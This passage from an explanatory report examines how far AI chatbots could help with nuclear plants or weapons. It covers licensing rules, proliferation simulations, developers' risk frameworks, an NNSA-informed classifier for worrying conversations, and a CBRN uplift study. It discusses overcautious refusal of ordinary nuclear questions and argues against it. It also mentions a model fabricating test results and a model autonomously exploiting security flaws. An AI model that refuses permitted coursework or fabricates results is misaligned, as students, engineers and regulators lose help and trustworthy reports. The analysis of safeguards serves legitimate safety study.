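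The United States already has most of this, including a regulator, trained engineers and a large grid. A novice's draft would be harder to turn into a plant in a country with no nuclear industry, however well the chatbot had written it.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

The IAEA's *Milestones Approach* gives the government overall responsibility for safety and calls for a competent, independent regulator and an owner or operator able to run the plant safely. In the United States, the licence holder carries the main legal duty. It can hire contractors to do the design or run the quality programme, but it remains responsible for the programme. The information it gives the NRC must be complete and accurate in all important respects. If it submits a test result fabricated by a language model, it has broken that rule, and blaming the software is unlikely to help much.

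The NRC decides whether there is reasonable assurance that the plant will be safe. It can refuse a licence, inspect the work, impose fines or order a shutdown, but the company remains responsible for the plant even after the NRC approves it. An individual could in principle apply for a licence, but the NRC would have to find that person technically and financially qualified to build and run a reactor.

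American states license professional engineers, who sign and seal certain designs. Much of the engineering inside manufacturers and utilities is exempt, so not all of a nuclear plant's calculations carry a seal. But the industry code for reactor vessels and piping, which the NRC makes mandatory, requires a qualified engineer to certify key design documents.

The *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) make engineers completely responsible for their work, however much of it AI did. Engineers must keep detailed records, including calculations, drawings, and input and output data. They must also take great care with data they give to an AI system, which matters when that data includes a supplier's secrets or export-controlled files.

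The main test is "responsible charge". Ethics training from North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT, 2026) explains that this requires an engineer who certifies work to have direct control over it and full professional knowledge of it. The engineer must also have the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

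This makes it hard for a novice to take a finished chatbot plan to an engineer and pay for a signature. If the plan specifies an emergency cooling tank of 200 cubic metres, the engineer can't justify that figure by saying the chatbot chose it. They have to work out how much water the reactor needs, which they could have done without the plan. For a small, standard structure, the rework might take a day. But no single engineer has full professional knowledge of every part of a reactor, so each specialist would have to rework their own parts.

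The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) discusses a similar case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, in which an engineer used AI-assisted tools to create design documents and then reviewed them only at a high level. The board has long welcomed new technology, provided that engineers use it professionally. Under North Carolina's definition, a high-level review would almost certainly fall short, because it wouldn't let the engineer explain individual choices. That definition long predates chatbots and already applied to engineers who signed a junior colleague's drawings without studying them.

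Enforcement is the weak point. A board can discipline an engineer, but it usually hears about a careless review only after a complaint or a failure. An honest engineer may also believe that a quick review was thorough, especially if the draft reads well.

### What the NRC's proposed overhaul would change

The NRC (2026) proposed its licensing overhaul on 1 July in a 553-page document with 17 measures. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), officials think the overhaul could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion.

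Some of the measures would let work start sooner. Once the NRC had formally accepted an application, a company could begin certain early construction under a general licence, without waiting for its own permit. Companies would also have more freedom to build parts of a plant that have no significance for safety. The requirements for what a construction permit application must contain have barely changed since 1968. Under the measures, the level of detail would depend more closely on what the NRC has to decide at that stage.

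Other measures would change how specialists make their case. Applicants could propose alternatives to fixed limits, such as those on temperature, pressure or dose, if they justified the alternatives with a risk analysis. A new, optional quality assurance standard would tie the amount of checking to how much each component matters for safety. Less hazardous reactors could use simpler siting rules, and emergency planning zones could vary with the risk from each plant.

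These changes would probably make expert judgement more important. A novice can copy a fixed limit out of the regulations, but an applicant who proposes a different limit has to defend the analysis behind it. A chatbot could write the argument, but the NRC's reviewers would ask where the failure rates came from and how uncertain they are.

The proposed measure that matters most for AI tools would let a plant's owner replace some of the calculation methods described in its safety analysis report without asking the NRC first, provided that it used an NRC-approved programme for testing methods and measuring their uncertainty. Owners now often need the NRC's approval for such replacements, even when the new method is better. Under the proposal, the NRC would review the programme more than each simulation. This could make it easier to use agents that write and run simulations, but the owner's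 specialists would have to catch errors that NRC reviewers might have caught before. Whether the change is worth making depends on how strict the programme is.

The overhaul is still a proposal. The NRC published it on 16 July and took comments until 31 August. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which follows the agency's published schedule, gives 26 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. Until then, applicants have to use the existing rules. The final version may differ from the proposal. Campbell reports, for example, that the NRC dropped some of its proposals on contested licensing hearings before it finished that rule in November.

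A second proposal followed in September. It would change earthquake design requirements, the licensing of control-room staff, defect reports and financial qualifications, according to Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). The NRC has also acted to limit its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. This change takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive first, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

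Reviews are already getting faster under the existing rules. The NRC reviewed a construction permit for TerraPower, another reactor developer, in 18 months instead of the planned 27, partly because of factors such as project management and clear communication, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). The Long Mott plant in Texas also got its permit on an 18-month schedule. Kovaleski notes in *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* that the company needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel. These times therefore aren't directly comparable with NuScale's 41 months, which covered a complete standard design.

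Faster reviews also need experienced reviewers, and the NRC has been losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", FedScoop reports. If applicants also use models to submit more and longer documents, the remaining staff will have less time to think about each one.

### How much faster a better drafting tool makes a project

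Suppose a reactor project takes 100 units of effort and drafting documents accounts for 20 of them. The 20 is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured it. A language model that cuts drafting by 95% leaves 1 unit of drafting and 80 units of everything else:

new total = 100 − (20 × 0.95) = 81

speed-up = 100 / 81 ≈ 1.23

The project takes 19% less effort, so the same team finishes it about 1.23 times as fast. Even if the model eliminated the drafting work, the speed-up would be only 100/80, or 1.25. If drafting is instead 50 of the 100 units, the same model cuts it to 2.5 units and the total to 52.5. That saves 47.5% of the effort and gives a speed-up of about 1.9, with a maximum of 2.

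How much of the work is drafting therefore matters far more than whether the model saves 95% or 99% of the drafting time. Twenty units of drafting may well be too high for a new reactor. On the rough assumptions used for the one-day drafting demonstration, writing up an application the size of NuScale's might take about 2.4% of the hours that went into it, and the application is only part of the project. For a company reformatting a finished analysis, 50 units may be too low.

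The calculation also leaves out checking. If specialists need 5 extra units to review the model's text, the total rises from 81 to 86 and the speed-up falls to about 1.16. Shorter regulatory reviews would increase the speed-up. If reforms cut the other 80 units to 60, drafting would take up 20 of 80 units, and the same model would make the project 1.31 times as fast. Models can also speed up some of the simulation work, which this example includes in the non-drafting units.

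Saving effort doesn't always shorten the schedule. Finishing a report early won't open the plant sooner if the next crew still has to wait for concrete to harden. But if 50 workers are waiting for an approved change request, drafting it a day sooner could save 50 worker-days.

All of this applies to an organisation that can do the rest of the work. A lone novice can't, so the 19% saving means nothing for them. A plant needs every stage to succeed:

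chance of a plant = chance of a good draft × chance of completing the other stages, given that draft

If the second chance is zero, the result stays zero even if a chatbot raises the first from 1% to 100%. The second chance is zero for a lone novice because one person can't raise the money, drill the site, weld the pipes and staff the control room around the clock. Labour alone would rule it out. If drafting made up 20% of NuScale's 2 million hours and a model saved 95% of it, one person would still have about 1.6 million hours of work left, or 810 years of full-time work.

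A novice might get help if the draft interested an investor, who could hire engineers and start a company. A few reactor companies have founders without a nuclear background. The engineers would redo the choice of design themselves because they would have to defend it, and the chatbot would mainly have helped the founder talk to them.

### A small private dam

Far fewer people can block the construction of some other structures. A landowner who wants a pond can build a small earth dam with a hired digger and soil from the same valley, and the dam needs no restricted fuel or licensed operators. Whether the owner needs a permit depends on the place and the dam's size. Missouri's dam safety law, for example, covers only dams at least 35 feet (about 11 metres) high, though other rules may apply to smaller ones.

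A chatbot's plan for such a dam could go straight to the person driving the digger. Suppose the plan sizes the spillway, the channel that lets floodwater pass safely, for half the rain the valley gets in a severe storm. When that storm comes, 20,000 cubic metres of water an hour run into the pond, and the spillway can carry only 10,000. If the pond covers one hectare (10,000 square metres), the water rises a metre every hour. An owner who left a metre between the normal water level and the top of the dam has about an hour before water starts running over it, and an earth dam can wash away quickly once that happens.

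The plan could look fine for years because most storms are smaller. An engineer would probably look up the rainfall first, then ask how well the soil holds water and who lives downstream. Water seeping through a badly compacted dam can carry soil away from the inside, and a drawing doesn't show how well the crew compacted it.

This kind of failure has killed people when no chatbot was involved. In 2006 the Ka Loko dam, an old earth dam on private land in Hawaii, burst and killed seven people. An investigation for the state concluded that water had probably run over the top because someone had filled in the spillway. The state had never inspected the dam, although it was large enough to require inspection.

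Having more checks helps even if each one is imperfect. If a plan has a fatal flaw and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding it, one reviewer would miss it 20% of the time, and three independent reviewers would all miss it 0.8% of the time. With no reviewer, the flaw always gets through. Real reviewers aren't independent, since they read the same documents and may share the same wrong assumption, so three would all miss the flaw more than 0.8% of the time. But a reactor project has far more than three reviewers, along with tests that don't depend on anyone reading the plan correctly.

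The quality of a chatbot's answer therefore matters more for the dam than for the reactor. The US Department of Agriculture publishes a free handbook on building ponds, and its local staff advise landowners. Landowners who rely on a chatbot instead of these resources may build a worse dam, but those who would otherwise have started digging without advice may build a better one, particularly if the chatbot prompts them to consider the houses downstream and hire an engineer.

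## How plans could contribute to harm and how that risk is assessed

Harm from a plan for a nuclear plant could be accidental or intentional. It could happen in four main ways: a novice attempts something unsafe, a flawed document enters a real project, a government uses language models to make up for a shortage of nuclear specialists, or someone studies a plant in order to attack it. Each involves different people and different barriers, so a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

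### Four ways a plan could lead to harm

A novice who tries to follow a chatbot's plan for a power plant will not get as far as building a reactor, because nobody will sell them the fuel and they have no money, staff or licence. The danger comes from smaller projects they might attempt instead. Hobbyists warned the student who built a fusor with Claude's help that the high voltage and X-rays could kill him. In the 1990s a Michigan teenager, David Hahn, collected radioactive material in a garden shed in the hope of building a reactor. He did not come close to building one, but the US Environmental Protection Agency had to dismantle the shed. A chatbot could encourage such projects by making them look easy, or discourage them by explaining the danger.

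When a flawed document enters a real project, the people involved already have a site, money, suppliers and a legal route to fuel, so most of the barriers that stop a novice don't apply. A language model makes it easier for them to produce convincing text, and an error in that text could reach the plant if reviewers, tests and inspections all miss it. Critics of automated licensing worry mainly about this. Of the four routes to harm, it is probably the most likely to arise from routine work with an ordinary chatbot. Safeguards that screen for bad intentions won't catch it because the people involved don't intend any harm.

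A government might have a research reactor but too few nuclear engineers for a weapons programme. Language models could take over some of the calculation and programming, and help train junior staff. The government would still need fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium in a weapon), the facilities to make it, and a way to keep inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies from noticing. A civilian power programme can provide people and facilities that a government later turns to weapons. Political scientists call it "hedging" when a government builds up such abilities legally and puts off deciding whether to make weapons.

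Attackers, such as a terrorist group or a hostile state, would learn almost nothing from a chatbot's plan for an imaginary plant. A language model could save them time reading public documents about a real plant, or help them break into its computers. They would still face armed guards, security arrangements that the NRC keeps out of its public library, and safety systems and crews prepared for equipment failures.

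Hacking has probably improved the most of the abilities that matter for these routes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that its Astra model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That should worry anyone who protects a power station, but it doesn't show that Astra could cause a nuclear accident, because getting into a company's computers is far from enough to release radioactive material.

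### A simulation of hidden weapons programmes

Allison and Herzog (2025) make the most detailed argument about governments, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an article in *Risk Analysis*. They argue that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a government has traditionally needed to design a weapon and hide the work. They think that, in the worst case, the most advanced models could rival a whole design team within a few years.

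Their direct evidence for this is thin. They point out that models went from undergraduate-level test scores in 2023 to some specialised scientific skills in 2025, but concede that these skills are often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's. They support the claim that models could guide work on reactors and fuel by citing the Oak Ridge workshop, where chatbots produced outlines but couldn't write working files for restricted simulation programs. Models have improved since then, but nobody has published a test of whether they can replace a country's nuclear specialists.

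Most of the article is about a race between hiding and finding. Allison and Herzog give would-be proliferators a score P for their ability to evade detection and the rest of the world a score D for its ability to detect them. The gap between the two is:

gap = P − D

They set P at 20 and D at 50 in 2025, so detection starts 30 points ahead. P grows along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then levelling off towards a ceiling of 120. D goes up in steps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. The gap then determines the chance of catching a secret programme:

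chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The chance drops sharply as P overtakes D. It is about 98% if the proliferators are 10 points behind, 55% if the scores are level, and 12% if the proliferators are 10 points ahead.

Allison and Herzog also assume that about ten countries have the necessary fuel-cycle knowledge and that each has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret weapons programme in any year, which gives a rate of 0.05 attempts a year. They then model three growth rates for P, with and without a large early investment in detection. In another version, governments make up to four times as many attempts when detection falls far behind. The table shows how many undetected attempts Allison and Herzog expect in ten years.

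| Growth in the ability to evade detection | Usual detection | Large early investment in detection | Usual detection, with more attempts when it lags | Large investment, with more attempts when detection lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles in 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Doubles in 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Doubles in 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

If 0.40 attempts are expected, the chance of at least one is 33%, and if 1.44 are expected, it is 76%. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI improves at a moderate pace. If AI improves very quickly, they think limiting the technology or trying to reduce governments' reasons for wanting weapons would achieve more than better detection.

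### What happens if the inputs are wrong

The first column of results hardly needs a simulation. Because the detection formula works like a switch, the answer is roughly:

undetected attempts ≈ 0.05 × 0.9 × years in which P is ahead of D

At the slowest growth rate, P overtakes D after about 6.3 years and stays ahead for the remaining 3.7, which gives a result of 0.17. At the middle rate, P is ahead for 5.6 years and the result is 0.25. At the fastest rate, P is ahead for 8.9 years and the result is 0.40. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of attempts and on when P overtakes D.

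The rate of attempts is a careful guess. If the true rate is half as high, all these results halve. Allison and Herzog check it against two secret programmes that began after 1991 and were later discovered, which gives 0.06 a year. But this count leaves out any programmes that stayed hidden, and two cases are very few to base a rate on.

The crossing date is less certain. The growth rates come from trends in computing and AI, such as the 25 months between GPT-4 and o3, and Allison and Herzog assume that the ability to hide a weapons programme grows at the same pace. But a language model that is twice as good at programming doesn't make a government twice as good at hiding a large industrial plant. If the link is weak, P might not overtake D for decades.

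The results also depend on the ceiling, which Allison and Herzog use to represent physical limits, including the supply of material. They set it at 120, about twice the level that ordinary detection reaches, and describe its effect as secondary because changing it moved their results by only about 40%. But if physical limits kept P from ever rising above 45, their formulas would give fewer than 0.01 undetected attempts in ten years, even with P growing at the fastest rate. Anyone who thinks material is the real obstacle is in effect arguing for a ceiling below D, and the simulation can't test that claim because the ceiling is one of its inputs.

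The benefit of investing in detection also depends on where the simulation stops. At the slowest growth rate, the investment appears to cut the risk by 98%, and Allison and Herzog treat detection as if it would stay ahead indefinitely. But by their formulas, P overtakes the improved detection after about 10.3 years, just outside the ten-year window. Over 15 years with no further upgrades, there would be about 0.21 undetected attempts with the investment and 0.39 without it, so the investment would cut the risk by a little under half.

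One of their sensitivity results also seems mistaken. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk when AI grows very fast. But that change only lowers the maximum chance of escaping detection from 90% to 85%, which would reduce the risk by about 6%.

The article is still useful for showing what someone has to believe to be worried. Allison and Herzog present the simulation as a way to structure the argument, not as a forecast, and they published a tool that lets readers change the numbers. The 33% and 76% figures shouldn't be quoted as the chance that AI will help a country build a bomb, partly because an undetected attempt can still fail.

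### The case that material is still the main limit

Allison and Herzog present much of the opposing case themselves. They attribute the past success of inspections to how hard fissile material is to get and how visible large nuclear facilities are. Inspectors have concentrated on the material because the last stages of making a weapon are harder to observe. A language model can't produce fissile material, so saving designers' time doesn't bring a government that has designs but no material any closer to a weapon.

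Allison and Herzog also cite a 2025 argument by Montgomery, another scholar of proliferation, that governments may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. In the past, complexity, tacit knowledge and weak institutions held such programmes back. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is a general commercial product, so most countries will already have people who know how to use it. This is a fair point about learning to use a chatbot, but it is less convincing about organising a secret industrial project, where a government also has to manage suppliers, keep thousands of people quiet and recover from accidents.

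Their better reply is that material and expertise aren't completely separate. Producing fissile material also takes specialists, and a government short of them could use language models to avoid mistakes. Better manufacturing tools might also make its facilities smaller and harder to spot. Detection has already failed without language models, as when inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991.

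On balance, the sceptics seem closer to the truth for now. A government with trained staff, money and some facilities could save time with a language model, and it is much better able than a novice to notice the model's mistakes. But the model would mostly save time on work that governments could already do with enough people, and they would still have to carry out the most visible part of the project. The time saved would matter most for a country that already has the material or a legal way to produce it.

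### How developers treat nuclear risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves, but not for nuclear weapons. It puts nuclear and radiological risk in a "research category" for risks that OpenAI thinks it needs to understand better. To set thresholds for a risk, OpenAI requires a plausible and measurable path to severe harm that wasn't possible with older tools and that would be immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI doesn't explain which of these conditions nuclear risk fails to meet. If a model gave significant help, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

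OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, gives the reasons. Much of the knowledge needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, and there are physical barriers such as the need for fissile material and special equipment. OpenAI therefore thinks nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The document includes nuclear attacks and accidents in its definition of the risk, but its two higher tiers mention only biological and chemical threats, so it is unclear which tier would apply to a model that gave a lot of help with a nuclear weapon.

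For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI assesses how much a model helps a "novice" compared with the tools available in 2021. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the field, which is more than most ordinary users have. Because the baseline is 2021, the measured uplift includes everything chatbots have added since then, so it should be larger than in a study that gives the control group a modern search engine. These rules may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had started rewriting the Preparedness Framework after the incident. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

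Anthropic seems to have moved in the same direction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties the safeguards a model must have to the model's abilities. An earlier version set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. In 2025, one threshold covered help for people with basic technical training, and a higher one covered help for moderately resourced state programmes, which is close to the case that worries Allison and Herzog. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version that took effect in February 2026, describes the weapons thresholds as chemical and biological only. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

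Google DeepMind kept nuclear weapons under a single CBRN threshold in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. That threshold concerns help for actors with low to medium resources, so it would fit a small group better than a government.

The documents that developers publish with new models don't fill the gap. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it doesn't run its own nuclear and radiological tests. It relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and doesn't publish the results. There is good reason for the secrecy, since detailed results could show people what works. But it means outsiders can't tell whether newer models are getting more dangerous in this area, or by how much.

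### Detecting conversations about nuclear weapons

The NNSA began assessing Anthropic's models in 2024. Its staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

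According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts to test the classifier without handing over users' conversations or government secrets. The NNSA confirmed which labels were right, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

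These figures are weaker evidence about real use than they seem. All three can be true only if roughly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, which leaves about 80 harmless ones if there were 300 prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would still have a 92% chance of flagging none of the 80. If a million people discussed nuclear topics with Claude and ten of them were dangerous (invented numbers), that classifier would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones but also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so around 99% of its alarms would be false.

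The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's real traffic. During a crisis in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. A second check is a sensible way to deal with false alarms, but Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for real conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that a legitimate researcher and a would-be bomb-maker can ask similar questions.

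The best-known critic is Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who co-wrote *Fission for Algorithms*. According to the institute's summary of Gault's (2025) WIRED article, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she called Anthropic's promise a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that Claude can reveal only what was in its training data, so if that data contained no nuclear secrets, the classifier is unnecessary.

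She is right that blocking answers doesn't prove the answers were dangerous, but public information can be harmful once somebody has put it together. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, recounts how John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at the university, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources in 1976, and the government classified his work. Like the Nth Country Experiment, the episode is only evidence about a paper design, but it suggests that an assistant that gathers and explains public material could be sensitive even if it contains no secrets. The classifier can also reveal that somebody is trying to build a weapon, which is worth knowing even if every answer they got was useless.

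### A test with a decision rule

The July 2026 Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues has the clearest rule of any published study for deciding when a language model helps too much. They recruited non-experts, who formed 527 teams across the four CBRN fields. One group planned without the model and then revised its plans with it the next day. A second group never had the model, and a third had it from the start. Experts rated qualities such as a step's accuracy or its chance of succeeding, and the researchers estimated the difference between the average ratings with and without the model.

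To exceed the full threshold, the model had to meet four conditions. It had to provide material uplift both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Enough of its instructions had to reach expert level, and more than 70% of the plans written with it had to involve practical technical instructions from it. Experts also had to rate the plans as at least as likely to succeed as past real attempts suggested. Only the radiological field showed material uplift. After Amazon added safeguards, a repeat test found that the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

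The nuclear teams showed no material uplift, although experts gave 26% of the plans written with the model an expert-level rating for instruction. This is mildly reassuring about smuggling, since participants played a smuggler with $75,000 who had to acquire nuclear material and take it across a border. They didn't design a weapon or a reactor, so the result provides very little evidence about a government with its own engineers and none about how well a novice can plan a power plant.

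The rule is also better at avoiding false alarms than at finding small but serious effects. On a scale from 0 to 100%, an increase has to be at least 10 percentage points to count. If a model doubled a plan's chance of success from 4% to 8%, the increase wouldn't count, though most people would want to know about it. The lowest average rating of the nuclear plans' overall chance of success with the model was 8%, so that rating couldn't have shown a 10-point gain even if plans made without the model had scored zero. Other ratings, such as accuracy, could have shown a gain that large.

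Requiring two comparisons to agree makes it even easier to miss a real effect. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. Gupta and colleagues want this strictness because a gain that appears in both comparisons is less likely to be noise, and setting the rule in advance stops a company from choosing a convenient one afterwards. For decisions about nuclear weapons, where even a small increase in risk matters, it would make sense to publish the smaller effects too.

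### What refusing questions about power plants would achieve

A developer could avoid all these judgements by having its chatbot refuse any question about how nuclear plants work. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) cited building nuclear reactors as an example of what the new classifier might block, although Anthropic describes nuclear energy as a harmless topic.

The argument for refusing is that chatbots make public material much easier to find and understand. A refusal would leave people to find and connect the documents themselves, and some would give up, even though everything would still be in the NRC's library. Those who give up are likely to be the least capable, and they were already furthest from doing serious harm. A government or an organised group could hire someone who can read the documents, or download an open model that no company can monitor. Allison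 and Herzog suggest extending export controls to downloadable models that people could adapt for proliferation. That would address part of the problem, but people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

Blocking questions about nuclear plants would harm many people. Anthropic warns that an overcautious system might refuse nuclear engineering coursework. A student couldn't ask a chatbot why a reactor needs cooling after shutdown, and a town councillor couldn't use one to prepare for a hearing about a proposed plant. Engineers at a large utility would probably get special access, but those at a small supplier, or in a country just starting a nuclear programme, might not. Some of these people work on safety, so blocking their questions could increase the risk of an accident.

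Refusal would also do little to prevent unintended harm. A hobbyist who can't ask about radiation may start the project anyway without hearing why it is dangerous. An engineer under deadline can get flawed text from another tool and would be no more likely to check it. A chatbot would help both of them more by answering and making clear which numbers it calculated, which it took from a document and which it guessed.

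The case for refusing narrow requests, such as how to get past a particular plant's security or hide material from inspectors, is much stronger. Few students or engineers need those answers from a chatbot, and those who do usually have official channels. The hard cases are reasonable questions about fuel or reactor physics in a conversation that is drifting towards weapons. A classifier applied to the whole conversation can handle these better than a list of forbidden words, provided a person reviews the alerts before anyone loses access.
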